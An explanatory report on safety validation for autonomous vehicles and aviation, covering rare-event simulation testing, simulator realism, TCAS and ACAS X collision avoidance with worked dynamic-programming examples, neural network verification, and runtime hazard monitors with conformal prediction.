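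Importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy, but it can also give infinite variance (Owen, *Monte Carlo*, 2018). Much of the research is therefore about finding a good sampling distribution, q. One approach, the cross-entropy method, repeatedly adjusts q towards the ideal distribution, but *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) identifies the rarity of failures as a major difficulty for this method.

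### Dense reinforcement learning and its successors

This weighting is harder to use in traffic because a run's weight is the product of the ratios of P to q for every move by every surrounding vehicle. If every driver behaved a little oddly at every moment, the product of thousands of ratios would vary widely between runs. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published by Feng, Sun and colleagues in 2023, reduces this variation by changing very few moves. The surrounding vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic, except that at selected moments one of them may make a hostile manoeuvre, with a probability set by a neural network.

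Training the network is hard because most moments contain no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed those moments and joined the critical ones together, which is why the method is called dense reinforcement learning. In one experiment they discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps, while ordinary reinforcement learning, which used all the data, failed to learn.

On a simulated two-lane highway, ordinary testing needed 190 million runs of 400 metres to measure the crash rate to within 30 per cent. Testing with the trained traffic reached the same precision in about 91,000 runs, some 2,100 times fewer. Crashes occurred in 0.32 per cent of those runs, compared with 0.000016 per cent in ordinary simulated traffic, so the average weight of a crash was about 0.00005, close to the figure in the worked example. Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two empty test tracks while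 it reacted to virtual traffic. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, and estimated that ordinary testing would have taken more than 20 million on each.

They also had a problem with bad weights. When they trained the network on data from its own changing behaviour, it caused more and more crashes during training, which looked like progress, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. Training on data from a fixed behaviour solved this.

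Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the estimates from ordinary simulated traffic. If the simulated drivers are unlike real ones, the estimates will be wrong whether they come from a hundred tests or 20 million. The study also varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road, so it could not have found hazards involving weather.

Several of the same researchers have since built the method into a test that outsiders could apply to any self-driving car. The test, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, checks known skills, such as reacting to a car that cuts in, and uses long drives through simulated traffic designed to be dangerous to find hazards nobody has listed. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of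 Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), they tested Autoware.Universe, a free driving system popular with researchers. It passed 6 of the 14 skill tests. In about 3,500 drives around a simulated test town, it had an estimated crash rate of three per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Commercial robotaxis use different software, so the figure does not apply to them.

The long drives found faults that a fixed list of tests would probably miss. In a small roundabout, Autoware planned a way around a car that had edged slightly into its path, then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in one particular position relative to each other. Liu and colleagues reported the fault and the developers fixed it. In a second case, Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was facing a red light, because its predictions did not account for traffic signals.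 The system's manual already listed this limitation.

### Choosing where to look

Another way to save effort is to start from simulated drives that nearly went wrong. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that examines drives without a collision. Foresee uses each road user's position, speed and heading to predict where paths would have crossed if someone had moved slightly differently. It then reruns the six or ten seconds around the riskiest moments with the nearest road user changed to a different vehicle or steering differently.

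With ten-second clips, Foresee found an average of 122 collisions across two research driving systems, compared with 88 for an earlier failure predictor and 53 for random selection. For one of the systems, the researchers also tried every second of every drive, which took about 43 days of computing. Foresee found 40 per cent as many collisions as this exhaustive search, and 27 per cent as many with six-second clips. So near misses are a good place to look first, but most of the failures in this experiment seem to have been elsewhere. Foresee attaches no weights to its collisions, so it finds faults but does not estimate how often they would occur.

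Each case takes a lot of resources to run on a test track or in a carefully reconstructed scene, so the choice of cases matters more. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, selected 118 cases from a pool of about 56,000 recorded segments of human driving, including 90 crashes. Their method spreads out its selections to reach rare situations, then weights the cases so that together they reflect normal driving. It describes each segment by 48 numbers derived from the motion of the car and the nearest vehicle, so it could fail to distinguish two segments that differ only in whether the road was flooded.

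### Generating the scene itself

Search methods explore the moves that a simulator allows. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo introduced in February 2026, can also create the scene. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, whereas most simulation models in the industry, according to Waymo, learn only from the developer's own road data. Further training taught the model to produce lidar measurements as well as camera images, to suit Waymo's sensors.

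Engineers can control a simulation in three ways:

- **Driving actions.** They can replay a real event with the car behaving differently, for instance to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.
- **Scene layout.** They can change the road and the traffic signals, and place other road users where they want them.
- **Language.** They can type a request for a different time of day, different weather or an entirely new scene.

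The first control addresses a weakness of older simulators that reconstruct a scene from recordings. If the car leaves its recorded route, the reconstruction breaks down visually, because the cameras never captured the new view. The World Model fills in what is missing, so the picture stays realistic, but the added part is a guess. It may leave out a child who was standing behind a parked van when the recording was made.

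Waymo's examples include a tornado, a lion, an elephant, snow on a street lined with palm trees, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. More ordinary examples include a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have detected, so the scene is based on a real event.

Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90 per cent of self-driving-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that is typical, simulating small variations on ordinary traffic would probably prevent more crashes than simulating spectacular scenes, such as those with elephants. Waymo published no accuracy measurements when it announced the model, so outsiders cannot tell how far to trust either kind of scene.

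### How close is the simulator to the road?

For testing, a simulator is realistic if the software drives in it as it would on the road. Developers can check this by comparing totals, such as how often a truck brakes hard in each setting, but Urtasun (2025) argues in *Simulator realism*, an article for the self-driving-truck company Waabi, that totals can match for the wrong reasons. A truck might brake hard in simulation because it falsely detects pedestrians in a crowd, and equally often on the road because it mistakes scraps of tyre for something else. The totals would match, but the simulation would not reveal the fault that occurs on the road.

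Waabi compares individual drives instead. Engineers take a real drive and build a digital copy of it, including the weather, the road surface and how everyone moved. The copy supplies the opening moments of a simulation. The same software release then drives on for some tens of seconds while the simulated road users react to it. Finally, the engineers compare the truck's simulated path with its real one:

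Realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reports a score of 99.7 per cent for its simulator, which Urtasun calls "irrefutable evidence" that it replicates real driving. Comparing each real drive with its simulated counterpart is a stronger test than comparing totals, but the score is weaker evidence than Urtasun claims. Urtasun does not say what the distance between the paired drives is relative to. If it is the distance travelled, a truck that covers 600 metres in 20 seconds could be 1.8 metres out on average, about half the width of a lane. Waabi's *Intelligence in motion* states that the score is an average, so 99 perfect matches and one drive at 70 per cent would also produce it. The five examples in Urtasun's article are routine highway manoeuvres, such as changing lanes for merging traffic, and score from 99.0 to 99.8 per cent.

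A paired test also needs a real drive for comparison, so Waabi can measure realism only in situations that a truck has already been through. It has to assume that the simulator remains accurate in situations that no truck has met. Mixed-reality tests reduce how much Waabi has to assume. A real truck drives on a real road while the simulator adds virtual traffic and obstacles to the truck's sensor data, so the brakes, tyres and road surface don't have to be simulated.

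Liu and colleagues compared overall crash statistics. Their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records, with a similar mix of crash types. This is good evidence about how people crash into each other, but weaker evidence about how they behave around an autonomous vehicle that stops for no visible reason. Liu and colleagues also bypassed the system's perception and gave Autoware the exact position of every object, so their test could not have exposed a car that fails to recognise a worker in yellow clothing. They name simulated sensor data and human behaviour as the two main gaps between simulation and reality.

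### What a generated flood would have needed

The Waymo World Model could generate a flooded street about two months before the San Antonio car drove into flood water, so that ability was evidently not enough to prevent the incident.

Someone would first have had to choose to simulate water across a 40 mph road, which is a different problem from still water in a cul-de-sac. Automated search would not have helped much, because the agents in these studies could choose only from options that people had given them. Feng and colleagues' vehicles, for example, could only change lanes, accelerate or brake. The language control removes that limit, but it doesn't help engineers decide what to ask for or provide its probability. Importance sampling needs P(x) to weight the results, so without a value for a flood on a fast road, a thousand generated floods would not give an estimate of the risk.

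A simulated flood would have needed accurate physics. Videos are good evidence of how flood water looks, but they rarely record its depth, how the lidar beam reflected off it or when the tyres lost their grip. If inaccurate physics let the simulated car drive through without trouble, training on that scene could teach the driving software to do the same on a real road.

The last task is to judge the response. A program that only counts collisions would not flag a car that entered the water and hit nobody. But a car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind, so the correct action depends on the traffic as well as the depth of the water. Even simple crashes can require judgement. Autoware repeatedly hit aggressive drivers who pulled out in front of it when it had the right of way. The other drivers were at fault under traffic law, but Liu and colleagues counted the behaviour against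 Autoware because a careful driver would have slowed down.

Waymo relies on its Critic for much of this judging and acknowledges that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over" new situations that real driving would reveal.

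## How does aviation turn past flights into safety systems?

In the 1980s, long before the first robotaxi, engineers used radar recordings to build simulated encounters between aircraft and tested collision-avoidance equipment in them. Accidents are now too rare to provide enough lessons on their own, so airlines and authorities learn mostly from flights that landed safely. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate of mid-air collisions for jet airliners at about one in every 650 million flight hours.

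An airliner records hundreds of measurements throughout a flight, such as its speed, height and engine power. In flight data monitoring, the airline downloads these recordings and runs software that looks for exceedances, moments when a measurement passed a set limit. For example, it might flag a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute shortly before landing. A single exceedance may come from a gust of wind, but if most of a month's exceedances come from one runway, the approach is a likelier cause, perhaps because controllers keep aircraft high for too long. The airline can then ask for a different procedure or train its crews for the steep descent, and check whether exceedances become less common.

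The recordings show what an aircraft did but rarely why, so airlines and authorities also invite voluntary reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme in the United States since 1976. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pools reports and flight data from many airlines in a national programme called ASIAS, because a hazard that each airline encounters twice a year can look like chance until someone combines the records.

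Air traffic control services count losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, as a substitute for counting collisions. *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), from CANSO, the trade body for these services, recommends that they also calculate the time to conflict. Two aircraft can be legally separated but converging fast, and a count of separation losses would miss that risk.

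### How near misses changed TCAS

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an airliner's last protection against a mid-air collision. It finds nearby aircraft by sending radio queries to their transponders, which reply with an identity and altitude. A traffic advisory warns the pilots that another aircraft is close. A resolution advisory instructs them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. TCAS also broadcasts each resolution advisory, so researchers on the ground can compare it with radar tracks to see how the pilots responded.

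This monitoring exposed a badly worded instruction. To make pilots climb or descend more slowly, an older version of the collision avoidance system announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, a study of French airspace in 2004 and 2005 found 15 cases in which pilots did the opposite. Others slowed down too late and flew through their assigned altitude. The next version, 7.1, replaced the instruction with "Level off, level off".

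Version 7.1 also fixed a more serious fault. On 1 July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS told one crew to climb, but they followed a controller's instruction to descend. The other crew followed TCAS and also descended. TCAS could reverse an instruction that was no longer working, but not if the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height. EUROCONTROL reports eight more occurrences of this kind in European airspace over the following five years. Version 7.1 detects this situation and reverses the instruction to the crew that is complying. Europe required it on all large civil aeroplanes from December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision, whereas Waymo's school-bus fix started reaching cars within weeks.

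Recordings do not help if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, then examined recorded traffic at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. It found more than 15,000 occasions when a helicopter and a commercial aeroplane came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reported that safety gaps remained 21 months after the collision, including an unresolved conflict over required altitudes on routes there.

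### Finding risk before the flight lands

NASA wants to shorten this cycle with an In-time Aviation Safety Management System. The system would continually monitor aircraft, traffic control systems, weather and airports, and search the data for anomalies and early signs of trouble. When a hazard reached a safety threshold, the system would act to reduce it and check that the action had worked.

The first part of the project concerned the airspace around airports. Researchers applied machine learning to airline data and studied human performance and fatigue, according to ExecutiveGov. Kyle Ellis, NASA's project manager, said this was "just beginning to scratch the surface of what's possible". *In-time aviation safety management systems for increasingly autonomous wildland firefighting operations* (Neogi, 2025) extends the idea to aircraft that fight wildfires with increasing autonomy. These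 operations have much less history than airline flying, so early signs of danger will probably be harder to tell from ordinary variation.

Too many warnings can also do harm, as experience with TCAS shows. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, examined more than four years of US advisories and found that most came during normal, safe operations. Just over half went to aircraft that were flying by sight and passing 500 feet apart vertically, as intended. Pilots who receive many such alerts may stop trusting them. Engineers struggled to reduce the number of alerts because TCAS has many interacting rules, and changing one can alter the collision risk in ways that are hard to predict.

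### Building traffic from radar

Since 2009 the FAA has funded a replacement, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Its engineers specify how aircraft move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out the best advisory for each situation, so the engineers do not write the rules for choosing one. To test the result, they need an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other.

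Katz and colleagues describe how researchers build an encounter model. They search radar recordings for pairs of aircraft that came close and extract variables such as altitude, speed and rate of climb. They then fit two Bayesian networks, which model how the variables depend on one another statistically. One network gives the probability of each starting situation and preserves relationships between variables, such as that higher aircraft tend to fly faster. The other gives the probability of each change from one moment to the next. A simulator draws a starting situation from the first network and moves it forward with the second to produce a plausible new encounter. The US models used to develop ACAS X were based on nine months of radar data from much of the continental United States.

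Recordings of modern air traffic include the effects of TCAS. When EUROCONTROL built a European model from more than 12 million flight hours, it removed the manoeuvres that followed recorded TCAS advisories. Otherwise, the simulated aircraft would have started avoiding each other before the new system acted.

### Working backwards from a collision

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results. For climb and descend advisories, a state consists of the height difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the previous advisory, and the time until they are too close horizontally. The actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory. The model gives the other aircraft random accelerations and varies how long the pilot takes to respond.

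A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a very large cost. Issuing an advisory has a small cost, and so does strengthening or reversing one. The expected cost of an action follows from the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s′) = min Q(s′, a′)

- s is the present state and a is the action.
- C(s, a) is the immediate cost of the action.
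- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state will be s′, and Σ adds up all the possible next states.
- V(s′) is the expected cost from s′ onwards if the system chooses the cheapest action, a′, at every later step.

Each state's cost depends on the costs of later states, so the computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. This method is called dynamic programming.

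In a simplified example, two aircraft are 20 seconds from passing each other, and the system decides whether to alert the pilot now and again 10 seconds later. The state is the number of height bands between the aircraft. The penalty is 1,000 if they end in the same band, plus 50 for each alert. Without an alert, the pilot's aircraft stays in its band with probability 0.5 and drifts up or down one band with probability 0.25 each. After an alert, the pilot moves one band away from the other aircraft with probability 0.9 and responds too late to change band with probability 0.1.

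Ten seconds before the aircraft pass, alerting is clearly better if they are in the same band. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 without an alert and 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 150 with one. If they are one band apart, it is 250 without an alert and 50 with one. The calculation for 20 seconds before they pass uses the lower figure from each case, 150 and 50. For aircraft in the same band at 20 seconds, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 50 = 100 without an alert and 50 + 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 50 = 110 with one.

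| Bands apart | 10 s: no alert | 10 s: alert | 20 s: no alert | 20 s: alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | **150** | **100** | 110 |
| 1 | 250 | **50** | 62.5 | **55** |
| 2 | **0** | 50 | **12.5** | 50 |

The bold figures mark the choice with the lower penalty. At 20 seconds, the system alerts aircraft that are one band apart but waits if they are in the same band. In this example, waiting avoids the penalty for a second alert. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the real ACAS X logic also delays some alerts for aircraft at nearly the same height, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. A short wait can show which aircraft will end up higher, so the system does not send the pilot in the wrong direction and then have to reverse the instruction.

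Waiting in the example also raises the chance of a collision from 1 to 5 per cent. If engineers think that is a bad trade, they can reduce the penalty for an alert from 50 to 20. Waiting then has a total penalty of 70 and alerting has a total penalty of 50, so the system alerts at once. Dynamic programming finds the policy with the lowest total penalty, but people have to set the penalties by deciding how many needless alerts they would accept to prevent one collision.

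In flight, the system looks up the stored costs once a second. Its sensors are imperfect, so it weights each state's costs by the probability of that state. Suppose that at 20 seconds there is a 30 per cent chance that the aircraft are in the same band and a 70 per cent chance that they are one band apart. The average cost is 73.75 without an alert and 71.5 with one, so the system alerts.

The early ACAS X model needed up to 10 million states, but a desktop computer could solve it in about ten minutes. The resulting table took up about 300 megabytes.

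### Tuning the costs

The first optimised table was not good enough to use in flight. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how engineers spent 15 months tuning the system for safety and pilot acceptance. They ran each version through simulated encounters, examined the failures and excessive alerts, changed the optimisation's penalties or the logic, and ran it again.

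Stroeve (2023) notes in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* that early versions penalised only near collisions and a few types of advisory, while later ones needed many more penalties, some of which depended on height difference and closing speed. The system's final behaviour therefore reflects many human judgements as well as the radar data.

Flight tests helped developers correct some problems that simulation had missed. Test crews flew 279 scripted encounters in two major campaigns, and the developers used the results to update their simulations and ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. A nine-month evaluation across the United States then showed that the traffic alerts and tracking software needed further changes.

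### Is ACAS X safer than TCAS?

Three comparisons favour ACAS X, although they used different versions of it. Kochenderfer and colleagues tested an early prototype in simulated encounters and in replays of real ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) gives results for several large sets of simulated encounters. The fullest is EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), which used its European model to generate encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours.

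| Study | Safety compared with TCAS | Resolution advisories compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues, prototype | 47% lower collision risk | 40% fewer alerts overall |
| *Adaptive Stress Testing* | 17% to 54% lower probability of a near mid-air collision | Not compared here |
| EUROCONTROL, all pilots comply | 16% to 24% safety benefit | About 60% fewer |
| EUROCONTROL, one pilot does not comply | About 47% safety benefit | Not compared here |

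TCAS was still slightly more effective when both aircraft carried collision-avoidance equipment and were between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. It also issued resolution advisories in 97 per cent of very close encounters, against 85 per cent for ACAS Xa. EUROCONTROL found that the encounters without an ACAS Xa advisory involved aircraft converging very slowly and did no harm to safety, but it recommended telling pilots to expect them.

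The usual validation method simulates each encounter without altimeter errors and adjusts the final height difference afterwards. Stroeve instead included the errors in the simulation from the start. A small error could trigger a different series of advisories and leave the aircraft at very different heights than they would have reached without it. The usual method therefore often underestimated the risk, more so for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. ACAS Xa was also more sensitive than TCAS to sensor errors in encounters where aircraft changed their vertical speed.

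Stroeve tentatively suggests that this may be because the developers tuned ACAS Xa in simulations that largely ignored such errors, whereas the cruder rules of TCAS were not tuned so closely to simulated conditions. The study tested a development version of ACAS Xa without satellite-based position reports, and its encounters did not represent the mix in any real airspace. Its findings are therefore more useful for identifying a risk in the optimisation method than for judging ACAS Xa itself.

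Pilots' responses to advisories mattered far more than the choice of system. Stroeve cites an analysis of 80,955 encounters near 20 large US airports, in which pilots responded to only 62 per cent of initial climb or descend advisories, excluding parallel approaches. A European analysis using a different method found that pilots had either not responded or done the opposite eight seconds after 10 per cent of initial advisories of all kinds. Many pilots who ignore an advisory say they could see the other aircraft. Some Airbus aircraft can follow advisories automatically, which might prevent more collisions than a better table would.

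### Where ACAS X stands in 2026

ACAS X is a family of systems, and its members have reached different stages.

| Version | Intended use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Airliners | FAA equipment standard since 2020; permitted in Europe since March 2025 |
| ACAS Xo | Special operations such as close parallel approaches | Permitted in Europe since March 2025 as an addition to Xa |
| ACAS Xu | Larger uncrewed aircraft | Technical standard published in 2020; not approved in Europe by April 2025 |
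| ACAS sXu | Small uncrewed aircraft | Technical standard published in 2022; not approved in Europe by April 2025 |
| ACAS Xr | Helicopters and air taxis | Technical standard expected in late 2025 |
| ACAS Xp | Light aircraft | Possible future version |

Although ACAS Xa is permitted, it has been slow to enter service. Maggard (2023) said in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the FAA, that no manufacturer had applied to certify an ACAS Xa unit, although the agency had stopped taking new TCAS applications in March 2022. In April 2025 EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe. The International Federation of Airworthiness published a commentary stating that ACAS X has been operating on commercial aircraft for years, but this is hard to reconcile with either document. At least 25,000 aircraft carry TCAS, so it will remain the usual system for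 some time.

The Washington collision has drawn attention to ACAS Xr, the helicopter version. TCAS worked as intended in that accident, but it does not issue resolution advisories close to the ground, and the airliner was about to land. A 2026 bill in Congress would make the FAA study whether ACAS Xa could give alerts at lower altitudes, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section*. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* reports an MIT simulation of the accident in which only ACAS Xr consistently avoided the collision. That result is encouraging, but simulating one encounter with a known outcome cannot show how often ACAS Xr would interrupt safe landings beside a busy helicopter route.

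### Why researchers compressed ACAS Xu

Many drones cannot climb as steeply as an airliner, so ACAS Xu can also issue advisories to turn. These require a larger table because the state has seven variables instead of five: the distance, direction and relative heading of the other aircraft, the two speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are too close vertically. With only ten values for each variable, the number of states would rise from 100,000 to 10 million.

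An early table for ACAS Xu took up about two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft electronics. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce its scores in under three megabytes. Waymo similarly distills large models into small ones, but here the "teacher" is a table. Engineers can check a table entry by entry, but a network also gives scores for every point between the entries, and it may be wrong at a point that no test included.

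In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues presented Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about a neural network for every input in a region. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 internal units, which output zero when their input is negative (off) and otherwise pass it on unchanged (on). With every unit fixed as on or off, the network reduces to linear equations that a computer solves easily. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by starting with the units undecided and considering a unit's on and off cases separately only when it cannot make progress otherwise.

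Reluplex checks a rule by searching for an input that breaks it, and the rule is proved if no such input exists. One rule said that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Reluplex proved this rule for the networks it checked, which no number of simulated flights could have done. It found a violation of a different rule. Later tools, including its successor Marabou, do the same work faster. Katz and colleagues credit the ACAS Xu networks with helping to start the field of neural network verification.

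These proofs cover one decision at a time, but avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions. A network could satisfy every rule and still turn an aircraft left, then right, then left again until it had no room. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran tested the complete sequence in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They found starting positions from which the networks allowed a collision, even assuming perfect sensors, an immediate response to every advisory and an intruder that flew in a straight line. Their result applies to the early research networks, not to the published ACAS Xu standard, which uses tables.

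*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) analyses the table-based advisories by treating the two aircraft as opponents in a game. It proves conditions under which a safe manoeuvre always exists, whatever the intruder does within its limits. The proof depends on the equations for how the aircraft fly and on sensors detecting the intruder.

Some researchers would replace the table with a network trained by reinforcement learning, the approach studied in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022). This approach avoids dividing the sky into a limited number of states, but Katz and colleagues warn that such methods are often brittle and need careful tuning to be safe.

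### When the traffic changes

The ACAS X prototype had an early problem because its model left out part of the real traffic. Its developers had not modelled aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways, because these aircraft fly close together but are seldom in danger. In simulations of these approaches, the prototype issued 10,363 advisories, compared with 7,580 for TCAS. The developers could find the problem because airliners had been making such approaches for decades and there were many recordings of them. ACAS Xo exists largely to deal with it.

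Drones and air taxis have no comparable record. A small drone may hover beside a building or follow a power line, and many carry no transponder. Researchers have built encounter models for small drones partly from maps of the infrastructure the drones are likely to inspect. Where data are too scarce, they rely on expert judgement. If the experts are wrong about how drones fly, the simulated tests will contain the same mistake, and a system may pass them easily without being safe in real flight.

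The right manoeuvres may also differ between aircraft. An air taxi can slow down or hover, which an airliner cannot, so *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) considers telling aircraft to change speed. According to Katz and colleagues, studies found that changing speed had little benefit in the last minute before a collision, though it may help keep aircraft apart earlier.

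Equipment standards are starting to cover the new traffic. In February 2026, new FAA standards took effect for systems that detect and avoid other aircraft, and for the radar those systems use. Radar can detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Unmanned Airspace quoted Robert Rose, chief executive of the automated-flight company Reliable Robotics, as saying that the standards include radar functions designed to support ACAS Xu and requirements for crowded urban airspace below 5,000 feet.

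EUROCONTROL's European model represents traffic from 2015 and 2016, plus one day in 2018, and does not attempt to model future operations. Its report therefore recommends monitoring ACAS Xa in service to catch risks that the simulated encounters did not include. However, the present monitoring depends on resolution advisories, and TCAS cannot issue one against an aircraft without a working transponder. An airliner could pass close to a drone that lacks one, and the encounter would not appear in the record of advisories.

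## How can a system notice a hazard it was never trained on?

A network trained to recognise cars, cyclists and pedestrians may mistake an unfamiliar object for one of these or miss it, as TCAS misses a drone without a transponder. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, a component that checks the system as it runs and signals when it may be unsafe.

To cope with an unfamiliar hazard, a system must sense that something is odd, understand what it is, and choose a safe response. Each step can fail while the others work. A car might sense an odd shape ahead but mistake a mattress for a concrete block, or recognise the mattress and swerve into a cyclist to avoid it. In the San Antonio flood, the car detected the water but still drove on.

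### Four signs of unfamiliarity

One way is to measure how far an input is from the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple distance monitor for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, number of edges and entropy (how varied the pixels are), and rejected any image with a value at the extremes of the training range. It rejected every image with heavy defocus blur, but with moderate frosted-glass blur it missed 85 per cent of the images on which the network made errors. A distance monitor detects only differences in the properties it measures, so it can miss an unfamiliar object that leaves those properties within their usual range.

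Another sign of an unfamiliar hazard is disagreement between models. A developer can train several models separately and compare their outputs. These tend to match on familiar scenes, because the models all learned from similar examples, but may differ on a strange one. The method can fail when the models share a gap in their training. If the recordings contained nobody in yellow clothing, for example, five models might all fail to detect the same construction worker.

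A monitor can also measure reconstruction error using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The network usually rebuilds familiar scenes well and strange ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests something new. This method can easily miss small hazards. *Vision and Language* (2026) describes COOOL, a collection of driving hazards such as animals, debris and smoke, many of which occupy less than 50 by 50 pixels. That is about 0.1 per cent of a 1920 by 1080 image, so even a badly rebuilt animal of that size would hardly change the average error. A monitor can instead measure prediction error by comparing the system's prediction of what happens next with what does happen, but this gives no warning until the unexpected event has begun.

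Finally, contradictions between sensors can alert a system to an unfamiliar hazard. According to Waymo, lidar measures shape, cameras read signs and colours, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. If radar detects a solid object where the camera shows only fog, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete. Agreement between sensors doesn't rule out a hazard, though. When only a sign marks a freeway ramp as closed, all three sensors may correctly show an empty road.

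### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

A network can handle a strange image correctly and fail on an ordinary one, so Dario and colleagues combined three monitors. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operational design domain, and the second was the distance monitor. The third recorded the range of the network's internal values during correct detections and flagged any values outside that range.

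The network made errors on 20 per cent of the ordinary test images. Together the monitors caught 48 per cent of those errors, but they also rejected 39 per cent of the images the network had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues concluded that this made the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

The third monitor gave the fewest false alarms on ordinary images. But when the researchers added moderate noise, it caught only 6 per cent of the errors, probably because the noise also disturbed the internal values it relied on. With light noise, the network was still right on 68 per cent of the images, but the distance monitor rejected almost all of them.

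### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and engineers have to choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. Conformal prediction sets that threshold from data to limit the share of dangers missed. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a vision-language model, which takes in images and text. The model received a camera image with the car's planned path drawn on it and estimated the probability that the path was unsafe.

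In its basic form, the method works as follows:

1. Collect n dangerous scenes that played no part in training the model.
2. Give each scene a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to "unsafe". A high score means that the model largely missed the danger.
3. Choose α, the acceptable share of missed dangers.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
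5. In operation, raise an alarm whenever the score of a new scene is q or lower.

With 99 calibration scenes and an α of 10 per cent, k is 90. If the 90th score is 0.85, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the model gives "unsafe" a probability of at least 15 per cent.

The method guarantees that

P(alarm | the scene is dangerous) ≥ 1 − α

This works because, if a new dangerous scene comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The monitor raises an alarm if the score takes one of the first 90 places, which has a probability of 90 per cent. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the threshold then has to be so loose that the monitor raises many false alarms.

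The guarantee also holds only on average. If animals on the road made up 2 per cent of dangerous scenes, a monitor could miss every one of them and still catch 90 per cent of dangers overall.

### When the guarantee fails

The proof depends on exchangeability, which means that the new scene could just as well have been one of the calibration scenes. An unforeseen hazard may break this assumption. A model that has never encountered anything like it might give "unsafe" a probability of 1 per cent, and the monitor in the example would give no warning. The 90 per cent figure does not measure how often this would happen.

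Coverage can fall even when every danger is familiar. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of dangers on dry roads and 45 per cent in snow, and snow accounts for a tenth of the calibration scenes. Its coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

If half of the dangers then occur in snow, coverage drops to 70 per cent. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this kind of failure, which occurs when harder conditions become more common than they were during calibration.

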